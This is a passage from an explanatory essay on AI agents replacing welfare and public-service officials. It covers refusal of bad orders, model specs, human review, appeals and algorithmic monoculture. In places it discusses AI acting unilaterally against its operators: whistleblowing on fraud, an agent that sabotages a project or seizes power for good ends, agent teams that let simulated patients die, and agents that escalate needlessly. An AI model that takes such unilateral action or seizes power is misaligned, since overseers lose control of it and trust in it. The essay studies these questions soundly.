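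Most bad orders are less clear-cut than a coup. Anthropic discusses a case where Claude, partway through a task, finds evidence of a huge fraud by the company it is working for. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue to acting alone, for instance by alerting the authorities. There may be an innocent explanation that Claude doesn't know about, Claude often can't check the evidence or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to trick it. Many copies of Claude could also repeat the same mistake. Anthropic adds that Claude should ideally object before it starts, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway.

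Claude may refuse without giving its reasons, but it must not pretend to help while holding back. This rules out the methods of several officials who quietly resisted their rules, such as the veterans' doctors who listed outpatients as future inpatients and the Boston housing clerks who defeated integration.

Raising concerns works only if somebody acts on them. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned the head of her department about Robodebt, did roughly what Anthropic asks of Claude, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. Declining the task is a stronger response, though a manager may be able to give it to a different model.

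### Obedience within limits

OpenAI has given its models less room to act on a conscience. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains that it wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

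OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed a model to push back politely, like a conscientious employee, but required it to respect the user's final decision unless a higher rule forbade the action. Those rules included bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. The model was not to enforce laws or morality, which ruled out whistleblowing. OpenAI reserved reporting for itself, saying that it might refer cases of imminent serious harm to the police after a person had reviewed them.

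OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the revised spec's five values is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. This description is closer to what Lipsky thought people want from officials. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

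Some legal scholars, including Cullen O'Keefe, argue for "law-following" agents, which would refuse illegal orders. One advantage of this standard is that legislatures and courts have already written most of it. Suppose a benefits manager tells an agent to close every file with a missing payslip as a "failure to cooperate". American food-stamp rules require the office to help the household first, so a law-following agent would refuse to close a file until the office had helped.

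The law is a weaker guide when it is harsh or in dispute. For years Dutch courts upheld the demand that parents repay €9,000 over a shortfall of €200, and an agent that only checked legality would have sent the bill. In Moscow, both the plotters and Yeltsin claimed to be acting lawfully, so an agent would have had to decide which of them was the government before deciding whom to obey.

### AI that speaks up unasked

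In March 2026, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill argued in Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that AI should do more than refuse, and should sometimes take the initiative to benefit people other than its user. Their human examples include a contractor who reports a safety flaw in a design and a city planner who raises the risk of flooding without being asked. In a benefits office, the user may be a clerk and the person at risk may be a claimant. Such an agent working on the Dutch files might have told its manager that thousands of families were getting enormous bills over small mistakes.

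One of the two main objections Davidson and MacAskill consider is that companies could use such drives to spread their own values or protect their own interests. They would therefore limit the drives to uncontroversial aims and require companies to publish them. Under this limit, an AI agent should not try to widen or restrict access to abortion. The limit is harder to apply than it sounds, because many disputes in frontline work are about what counts as help. A reminder that a claimant might qualify for another benefit looks kind to a caregiver and wasteful to an enforcer.

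The second objection is that an AI that cares about good outcomes might seize power to bring them about. To reduce this risk, the proposal's supporters would train narrow habits, such as pointing out large risks, instead of broad goals such as human flourishing. These habits would rank below honesty and obedience to human oversight. The supporters accept that this gives up some of the benefit, since an agent with narrow habits may do nothing in an unexpected situation. They also concede that good intentions could make misconduct harder to interpret. If an agent sabotaged a project, investigators would have to work out whether it was seeking power or trying to prevent harm.

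An agent that flags a problem and then waits for a decision seems fairly safe, and it would have been useful in several of the benefits scandals. But staff could come to ignore it if it flagged too much, as Copenhagen's dispatchers often had reason to ignore their alerts.

### Who chooses the conscience

When a government or company replaces a thousand clerks with Claude, it replaces consciences shaped by many families, religions and schools with one shaped by Anthropic. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that the public should decide the principles such an AI follows. He praises Claude's constitution, where Anthropic sets out those principles, as thoughtful and open, but argues that publishing it doesn't make Anthropic accountable to the people the principles affect.

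In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans, and the result overlapped with Anthropic's own principles by roughly half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution ignores this experiment. The experiment shows that public input is feasible, but the partial overlap doesn't mean that the public rejected the rest of Anthropic's principles, since people may simply not have thought of them. Public input also wouldn't settle every case, since a majority in Rowan County might have sided with Davis.

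Abiri's other objection concerns the armed forces, where refusal matters most. Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. American forces still used Claude during the strikes on Iran. Anthropic's managers made this refusal and based it on a contract, so it is not evidence of what Claude would do with an order it ought to reject.

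### When each agent leaves it to the others

Someone can refuse a harmful order only after noticing the harm and seeing it as their business. Indiana's welfare offices made this unlikely by dividing each case among workers who saw only a piece of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model and found that the teams can have the same problem.

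In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating *t* patients costs an average of 500 + 35*t* dollars, so the budget covers at most 14. Even a perfect program that kept to the budget would let half of the sepsis patients die, so an agent had to disobey the instruction about cost to save nearly all of them.

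Single agents favored saving patients more than teams did. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts for eight programmer agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

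The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The model that read the records had access to the number of patients each program had missed, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support them with quotations.

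Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help on this task, nor did making programmers escalate concerns to the manager or having agents review one another's work. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to give the whole team a written safety specification and make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. Teams with this arrangement achieved results similar to those of single agents.

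The pattern was weaker in the other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility explained these gaps less clearly. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 produced less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Most of the newer models showed smaller differences.

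All the models were Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently, and some of the researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the standard, though a hospital might have had a reason for its budget. But if a team misses more than half of the patients a single agent would have caught, and no one tests the finished program, the team has hardly weighed the budget against those patients' lives. An office that divides a claimant's file among several agents would need to give one of them the whole file and the authority to stop the decision.

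## Human review and appeals as safeguards

Michigan's welfare agency, UnitedHealth and Seattle's fire department have all defended their software by pointing out that people make the final decisions. Suppose an AI agent proposes to stop the hospital patient's benefit because her form came a day late, and a reviewer has to approve the proposal. The file shows that the form missed the deadline, so the proposal looks correct. To look beyond the dates, the reviewer needs time to ask why the form was late and a way to learn facts the file leaves out, such as phoning the claimant. The reviewer also needs the authority to keep the payment going, and must not be penalised by her employer for using it. If any of these is missing, she will probably approve the proposal.

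Human reviewers often have little time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves just over four seconds a page. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had decided, without AI, in favour of companies that buy old debts. In 4 percent, defects should have prevented a judgment, and in 10 percent the award should have been smaller.

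Disagreeing with the software can also mean more work for a reviewer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises Dutch caseworkers on benefit claims. Officially, the caseworker has the final say. But a participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that caseworkers who disagree with Avola may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. If agreeing requires no explanation, a busy caseworker has a reason to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

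### How well people oversee software

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of human oversight. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. They accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

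Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled risk scores, but frequently to detain people recommended for release. Green concludes that oversight policies make flawed software seem safe and shift the blame for its mistakes from the leaders who chose it to frontline staff.

The evidence for this is strong when the task is to catch wrong predictions. It is weaker when the task is to decide whether to show mercy, because many of the studies score people on how well they predict an outcome such as a new arrest. A clerk who accepts a late form from a hospital patient isn't predicting anything, so these studies can't show whether she was right to override the software. Green also acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners overrode many of their tool's errors.

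Not everyone defers to computers, either. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this double standard. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful. In a separate experiment, 124 police officers seemed to trust an algorithm's advice mainly when it confirmed what they already thought.

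Selective trust of this kind may be worse than always deferring to the software, because a reviewer who questions the software's mistakes about some groups but not others adds a bias that the software may not have had.

*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews with 13 people who worked in children's services in Britain and the United States. Nine said they combined a tool's output with their own judgment, five said they ignored it, and only one deferred to it (some fell into two groups). Those who ignored it tended to understand the tool poorly, rate human judgment above it, and feel that nobody listened to their complaints. One of them explained that on a home visit she could see whether there was food in the fridge, which might not appear in a database.

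People may not know how they use such tools, though. The worker who deferred had said earlier in the interview that the tool's warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the worker had met and had no concerns about, the worker said she would investigate at once. Five of the 13 were also not yet using the tool, so their answers were hypothetical.

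### Checking advice from language models

Unlike risk scores, LLMs can argue for their advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an LLM, which consistently argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the helpful model's view 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one's 21 percent. Without that feedback, participants accepted the unhelpful model's view 48 percent of the time and the helpful one's 38 percent, so they had not learned to tell the two apart.

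Most benefit offices resemble the version of the experiment without feedback. If a reviewer approves a wrongful refusal and the claimant gives up, the case looks the same as a correct refusal. The experiment probably overstates the danger for reviewers who can consult a file, since its participants could check the model's reasoning only against their own.

Worledge and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers can check an AI's recommendations. They trained 66 law students to review debt cases and gave about half of them an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passages it relied on, so students could check them in the original document. Each student had up to ten minutes per case.

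Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 percent for students without it, and took a quarter less time. They made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance of the debt. They sometimes accepted wrong advice on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

This is the most encouraging result for human review, and the task explains much of it. The students could check the file to see whether a sworn statement supported the date of the last payment. None of the seven requirements involved judging whether the debtor deserved more time or why the debtor had not replied.

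The students also had more than twice as long as the court's attorneys. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical pathology, found that time pressure increased the influence of AI advice on people's final judgments, while professional experience reduced it. An office that introduces an assistant and then doubles each reviewer's caseload could therefore lose much of the benefit.

Such advice can help caseworkers too. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy on questions about benefits by an average of 40 percent in a randomised trial, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, however, caseworkers tended to use it less over time. They will still need to check its answers, because even the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 5, answered about 77 percent of the test's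 459 questions about SNAP correctly.

### Rights to a hearing or a human decision

A hearing can bring out facts that are not in the file. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City had to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, because a person who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. The recipient must receive notice with reasons, and must be able to speak in person, present evidence and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official must then decide the case and explain why. The court thought written objections were unrealistic for many recipients, who might not write well enough to make them.

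The hospital patient could explain at such a hearing where she had been, but she would first have to open the notice and request the hearing in time, which is difficult from a hospital bed. The official also has to apply the regulation, so she might still lose unless a hardship clause or some other lawful exception applied. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court limited the right to a hearing by allowing the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government.

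European law focuses more on who decides. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Green points out that the word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add an employee who approves everything, although British guidance says this doesn't count as human involvement.

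The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an agency that computes fraud scores for a benefits office might be making the decisions even though a clerk signs the letters. But someone has to prove how strongly the clerk relied on the score, which a claimant can rarely see.

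The EU's AI Act comes closer to listing what a reviewer needs. It classes many systems for welfare eligibility, credit scoring and emergency dispatch as high-risk. Makers of these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override them. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or protect reviewers whose managers think they override the system too often.

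These duties are not yet in force. In summer 2026, what Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) describes as the first major amendment to the Act took effect. It postponed the rules for the uses just described to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The data protection rules apply in the meantime.

### When claimants use AI too

Appealing has always taken energy and skill, and most patients never appeal an insurer's refusal. AI can help claimants understand a refusal, find the right rule, meet the deadline and write the letter. For the hospital patient, it could also attach the discharge papers that the office never asked for.

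If many people do this, offices may struggle to keep up. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) found 84 cases in 11 countries where officials or other reputable sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. The surges affected courts, complaints, benefits and other services. In 87 percent of the cases, people used LLMs to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

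Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these surges. Officials asserted that AI was involved in 58 of the cases, but officials in an overloaded office may find AI a convenient explanation, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The surges have caused only moderate strain so far.

More appeals can mean more justice as well as more work. Suppose a court hears 1,000 claims a year and claimants win 30 percent of them. If AI leads people to file 550 more claims and the success rate stays the same, 165 more people win what the office should have given them, and the court has to read 385 more claims that fail. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves the German claimants' chances of winning, but even an unchanged success rate would mean that many people with good cases had not gone to court before.

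Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases.

| Response | Cases | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdles, such as fees, limits on submissions or visits in person | 14 | Deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most |
| Redesigned services, such as structured forms and identity checks | 13 | Major changes can take years |
| AI tools for officials | 21 | Legal limits and dependence on suppliers |

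Governments could also cut the benefits themselves, though this usually requires legislation. Schmitz and colleagues expect offices to be tempted by hurdles because they can be introduced quickly and have worked before. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Many places prohibit fees for welfare applications, but those bans don't necessarily cover appeals or requests for one's own file.

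A fee filters claims by what people can afford rather than by merit. A €50 charge might stop a mother with no savings from challenging a wrongful refusal, while a richer person with a hopeless claim pays it without much thought. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now and connect them to digital identity systems, which would make it possible to limit how many claims each person files. That would be fairer than a fee, provided people without a digital identity could still apply some other way.

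### Escalation rules

An office can make human review more useful by giving reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and proposes to refuse 1,000 of them. Reviewers would need about 667 hours to spend four minutes on each file. If the agent escalated only the proposed refusals, reviewers could spend half an hour on each, long enough to phone the claimant, and finish in 500 hours.

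The rule would leave the 9,000 approvals unchecked, including payments that are too low, so reviewers would need to sample those too. The rule also works better if its triggers are facts anyone can verify, such as a proposed cut in someone's only income or an unanswered letter. An agent that decides for itself when a case is hard may miss the hospital patient, whose late form looks simple. Agents with a general instruction to be cautious can escalate far too much, as the specialist teams in *DiscernBench* did.

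### Records of agreement as well as exceptions

Records can show whether reviewers are really reviewing. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their decisions. But if staff must give reasons only when they depart from the software, as Avola's users may have to, they are held to account only for disagreeing with it. An office could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases that includes both agreements and disagreements. The log should also include what the reviewer checked and any request for an exception that she refused.

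The share of recommendations that reviewers overturn is a poor measure of human review on its own. Reviewers should seldom overturn a very accurate system, though some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. A quota for overturning recommendations would push reviewers to reject good advice. An office could learn more by occasionally slipping test files with known mistakes into reviewers' work. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed would also give them the prompt feedback that Jones and colleagues found people need.

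### Testing on an office's own past cases

Before buying an agent, an office can test it on past cases, but it can't assume that those cases were decided correctly. Worledge and colleagues found that the Los Angeles court had granted every request in a random sample of 92, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. A program that approved everything would have matched the court on every request and missed all six. The researchers therefore had three trained law students label each case and used the majority answer. They used 20 cases to develop the assistant and kept 168 to test it. They also replaced defendants' names with ones associated with different races and genders, which changed the assistant's average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

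Relabelling is harder when the question is whether someone deserves an exception, because staff would first have to agree on the answers, as they would for training cases. Old files also lack facts that nobody collected, so the office should add cases where the right response is to ask a question.

The test should include the reviewers, since a good model can still mislead people who can't judge when to trust it. Simulations can't replace such a test. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an LLM that flags mistakes in SNAP files before payment, and allows for reviewers who fail to act on a correct flag. But it creates the flags by randomly altering a list of known errors, so it can't show how often a real model would be right, though it can help an office plan its staffing.

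Green would make evidence of this kind a legal condition for using the software. Before using it, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show that its reviewers can oversee it, and win public approval. This would be slow, and suppliers now replace their models so often that an agency might have to repeat the test several times a year. The agency could at least keep the same relabelled cases, add recent ones, and rerun them with its own staff before each model change.

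## Many decision-makers replaced by one model

The model behind an AI agent may have taken over the work of hundreds of people. Replacing that model can change how an office treats everyone from one day to the next, whereas replacing one clerk affects only the files that clerk handles.

The table picks out the kind of hidden moral judgment that seems to matter most in each job, though every job involves all five.

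| Job | Main judgment | Who made it | Where it goes under automation | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit caseworkers | How hard to help | Caseworker | Nobody, if the software has no step for it | Appeals, or a fall in enrolment |
| Debt recovery officers | How to classify a mismatch in earnings | Compliance officer | Policy writers who choose the formula | Court cases, often years later |
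| Housing caseworkers | Whom to serve first | Caseworker | Whoever designs the score or writes the prompt | Rarely, since nobody knows how the other household would have done |
| 911 call-takers | How to classify a call | Call-taker | Model developer, and whoever sets the alert threshold | When a crew arrives, if one goes |
| Child-protection screeners | How hard to enforce | Screener | Mostly stays with the screener, though a score influences it | A child comes to harm, or a visit finds nothing |
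| Insurance adjusters and medical reviewers | How hard to contest a claim | Adjuster, nurse or doctor | Managers who tune the software and set targets | Appeals, which few people file |
| Content moderators | How to classify a post | Moderator, within detailed rules | Policy writers and the model developer | User appeals or public protest |
| Service clerks | Whether to make an exception | Clerk | Whoever words the policy, and the model developer | Complaints, or an audit of refunds |
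| Officials facing a wrongful order | Whether to obey | Each official | Model developer | Often only after the harm |

Software has to classify a case to process it, so its designer must provide for that judgment. But it can run without anyone phoning an employer about a missing payslip, so the judgment about how much effort to make on a case is the most likely to disappear altogether.

In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 studies of public agencies and found that staff lost the most discretion in employment services, where software sorts job seekers into categories. In Poland, staff overrode the software in fewer than 4 percent of cases, even though some of its criteria, such as willingness to commute a long way, did not appear in the law. Portuguese employment staff kept most of their discretion, partly because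 their software ran on outdated data. Police kept the most, but the review included only one study of policing and one of courts, too few to generalize about either sector.

### Two refusals in a row

Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply for a benefit, and each clerk wrongly refuses 5 percent of them at random. The clerks refuse 500 people in the first round. If all 500 ask again and different clerks decide, 25 are refused a second time, which is 0.25 percent of all applicants. Now suppose one model makes both decisions and wrongly refuses 500 people because of a consistent error, for example giving no weight to hospital letters. It refuses nearly all of them again, so the rate stays close to 5 percent.

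Real clerks are not fully independent, because they share managers and training and may distrust the same excuses. If the second clerk wrongly refused 20 percent of the people the first one had refused, 100 people would be refused both times. The tests on retail returns showed that models aren't perfectly consistent, so some people would be approved on the second try by luck.

A model may also make fewer mistakes in its first decisions. In the next table, the model wrongly refuses only 2 percent of eligible applicants, but it repeats every mistake on appeal.

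| Eligible people without the benefit | Independent clerks (5% error) | One model (2% error) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first decision | 500 | 200 |
| If everyone appeals | 25 | 200 |
| If one in ten appeals | about 450 | 200 |

The clerks do better only if more than about 63 percent of those refused help go on to appeal. Far fewer usually do, so a more accurate model could leave fewer people without help even though appealing to it is useless. An office could get most of the benefit of both the model's accuracy and a useful appeal by using the model for first decisions and people for appeals. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result, that organisations choosing among candidates can make worse choices overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them would use alone.

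The best real data on repeated refusals come from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4 million applications from 2018 to 2022 that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected for all ten. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, only about 0.02 percent would have been.

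Some of those people may simply have been poorly suited to all ten jobs, but when the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each applicant passed at least one. The models also shared data. The company that made them stored people's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt an applicant's chances at several jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, whose decisions looked independent of one another. That comparison probably makes the firms look better than they are, because experimenters invent the applicants in such studies and tend to give them similar qualifications. Real applicants differ more, so even independent employers would reject some of them repeatedly.

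Buying a second model from another company may help less than an office would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, whereas random picks would match a third of the time. People would probably also agree more than a third of the time, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The more worrying finding is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

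Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent would have been left out. All the firms used the same job description, though, so a good employer might have rejected many of the same people.

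### What one model makes easier

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger of one algorithm shutting people out everywhere is overstated. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them goes without whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If they do share one, the runner-up for the first job is then at the top of the list for the second. The paper concedes that a shared algorithm can exclude more people if everyone who scores above a fixed threshold gets in.

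A city with 50 free housing places will fill 50 however it ranks people, so a model's mistakes change who is housed but not how many. A benefits office has no fixed number of places, so a wrongful refusal there helps no other applicant. Even in housing, a household that a model ranks too low this month may stay near the bottom as new people join the queue, though a different caseworker might have noticed it.

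A single model can also remove luck from the result, though its standard might still be a bad one. The result would no longer depend on which disability examiner an applicant got, or on the day a homeless household turned up, as it may have done in the records that Pokharel and colleagues studied.

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how easily consistent decisions can be mistaken for good ones. The researchers simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. They kept the evidence the same and changed only the instructions given to the chair, who made the decision, and the deputy.

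| Chair's instructions | Chose to operate now |
|---|---|
| No particular personality | 57% |
| Autocratic | 93% |
| Avoidant | 2% |

Surgery remained the plan in nearly all decisions, so the instructions mostly changed its timing. Without personality instructions, the chair reached the same decision in all three runs for half of the cases. With the autocratic or avoidant instructions, it did so for 85 to 90 percent. This higher agreement is weak evidence of reliability, because a chair that chooses one option 93 percent of the time will choose it in all three runs for about 80 percent of cases by chance (0.93³).

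The strongest argument for one model is that an office can audit it and correct it everywhere at once. If the office finds that an agent gives no weight to hospital letters, it can change the agent's instructions and rerun every past refusal. Correcting the same habit in a thousand clerks would take months of training, and nobody could rerun their old decisions.

The hiring data show that audits are useful but can miss problems. Across all applications, the pymetrics models recommended black applicants 90 percent as often as white ones. American regulators may investigate when that figure is below 80 percent. The company's researchers had looked at similar totals and found no problem. When Bommasani and colleagues checked positions separately, about 11 percent of them fell below the 80 percent mark for black applicants by more than chance would explain. Few outsiders get access to such data.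 Central control also doesn't guarantee a quick correction. Australia's government could have stopped income averaging for everyone at any time, but it took four years to do so.

### An indifferent bureaucrat

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) thinks that AI in government is often best compared to a street-level bureaucrat, and she objects to treating it as a neutral source of knowledge or a kind of policymaker. She argues that its disposition is often like that of the indifferent bureaucrat in Zacka's account. She also argues that AI can make the dispositions within an agency too alike, which matters if Zacka is right that colleagues with different leanings correct one another.

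Several of the older systems fit her description well. Michigan's MiDAS, for example, made fraud accusations that involved no dislike of the people accused and took no account of why their answers were late.

Vredenburgh's claim about indifference fits language models less well, because an office can change their decisions by instructing them differently. Instructions about personality changed how often the retail agents tested by Borkakoty and colleagues refused refunds. In the simulated hospital, such instructions took the chair from almost always choosing to operate at once to almost never doing so. Indifference therefore seems to depend on the system and its instructions. Vredenburgh claims only that AI is often indifferent, so lenient models don't refute her, but an agency that ends up with an indifferent agent in 2026 has less excuse for it.

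Her worry about uniformity holds up better under the test. Like an office full of identical caregivers, an agent with lenient instructions is lenient in every case, including those where an enforcer would have asked a useful question.

An office could try to recreate the mix by running two agents on each file, one with a caregiver's instructions and one with an enforcer's, and sending disagreements to a person. This would improve on Zacka's office in one way, since both would look at every file. But two agents built on the same model would probably miss the same things. They may also take on only part of the personality they are given. When Bai and colleagues described only the chair's character, without rules of conduct, the autocratic chair still decided quickly and the avoidant one still delayed. But the avoidant chair did not pass the decision to the patient's family, and the autocratic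 one did not ignore warning signs, although psychological research on such leaders would predict both behaviors.

Human colleagues also change one another's minds. Moon and colleagues noted that child-welfare workers take ambiguous cases to meetings with other caseworkers and supervisors and found that LLMs on their own did not reproduce this process.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) dismiss "faux personality plurality", their term for personalities that developers add through further training, as too easy to change to be reliable. A manager who finds the caregiver agent expensive can delete it in a minute, while getting rid of a stubborn clerk takes some effort and may attract attention. This objection is strong if the mix is meant to resist bad orders, but weaker if it is only meant to make someone take a second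 look at a late form.

### Keeping judgment with officials

Schmitz and Bryson want AI to strengthen what officials can do while people remain responsible for every outcome. In their view, a model can't take on that responsibility because punishment doesn't deter it and its operator can alter or delete it at will. They warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility vanishes because people mistakenly assign it to a machine.

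Their framework requires an agency to keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, make sure people can verify that the system works correctly, and use AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law or provide long-term stability. They argue that an official can check a system's output without understanding its inner workings. For example, if a model lists the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both and check the list.

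The second condition is easy to meet for that task but hard to meet for mercy, because no document shows whether a claimant deserved an exception. The official has to make the judgment again from scratch, and an official without time to do so takes the blame for a decision the model made. Schmitz and Bryson recognise this danger and say that accountable people must also have real discretion. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, similarly favours a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without displacing them. He would first identify the decisions that must stay under human control because they involve fairness or rights.

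Goldsmith and Yang (2026) are more optimistic. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, they argue that AI can increase both officials' discretion and their accountability. People usually assume that the two conflict, because varied decisions are harder to check. But AI can take over routine work and gather the facts, leaving officials more time for difficult cases, while managers use the records it produces to spot decisions that look wrong. Goldsmith and Yang call this accountable discretion.

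Their argument is mainly conceptual, and their examples are mixed. In Denmark, caseworkers used a score for the risk of long-term unemployment as one input and discussed borderline cases together, but they said the scores drew attention to easier clients. In Brazil, environmental police whose commanders could follow their patrols on a screen focused more on what the system measured, such as how often they patrolled, and less on their own judgment of a situation.

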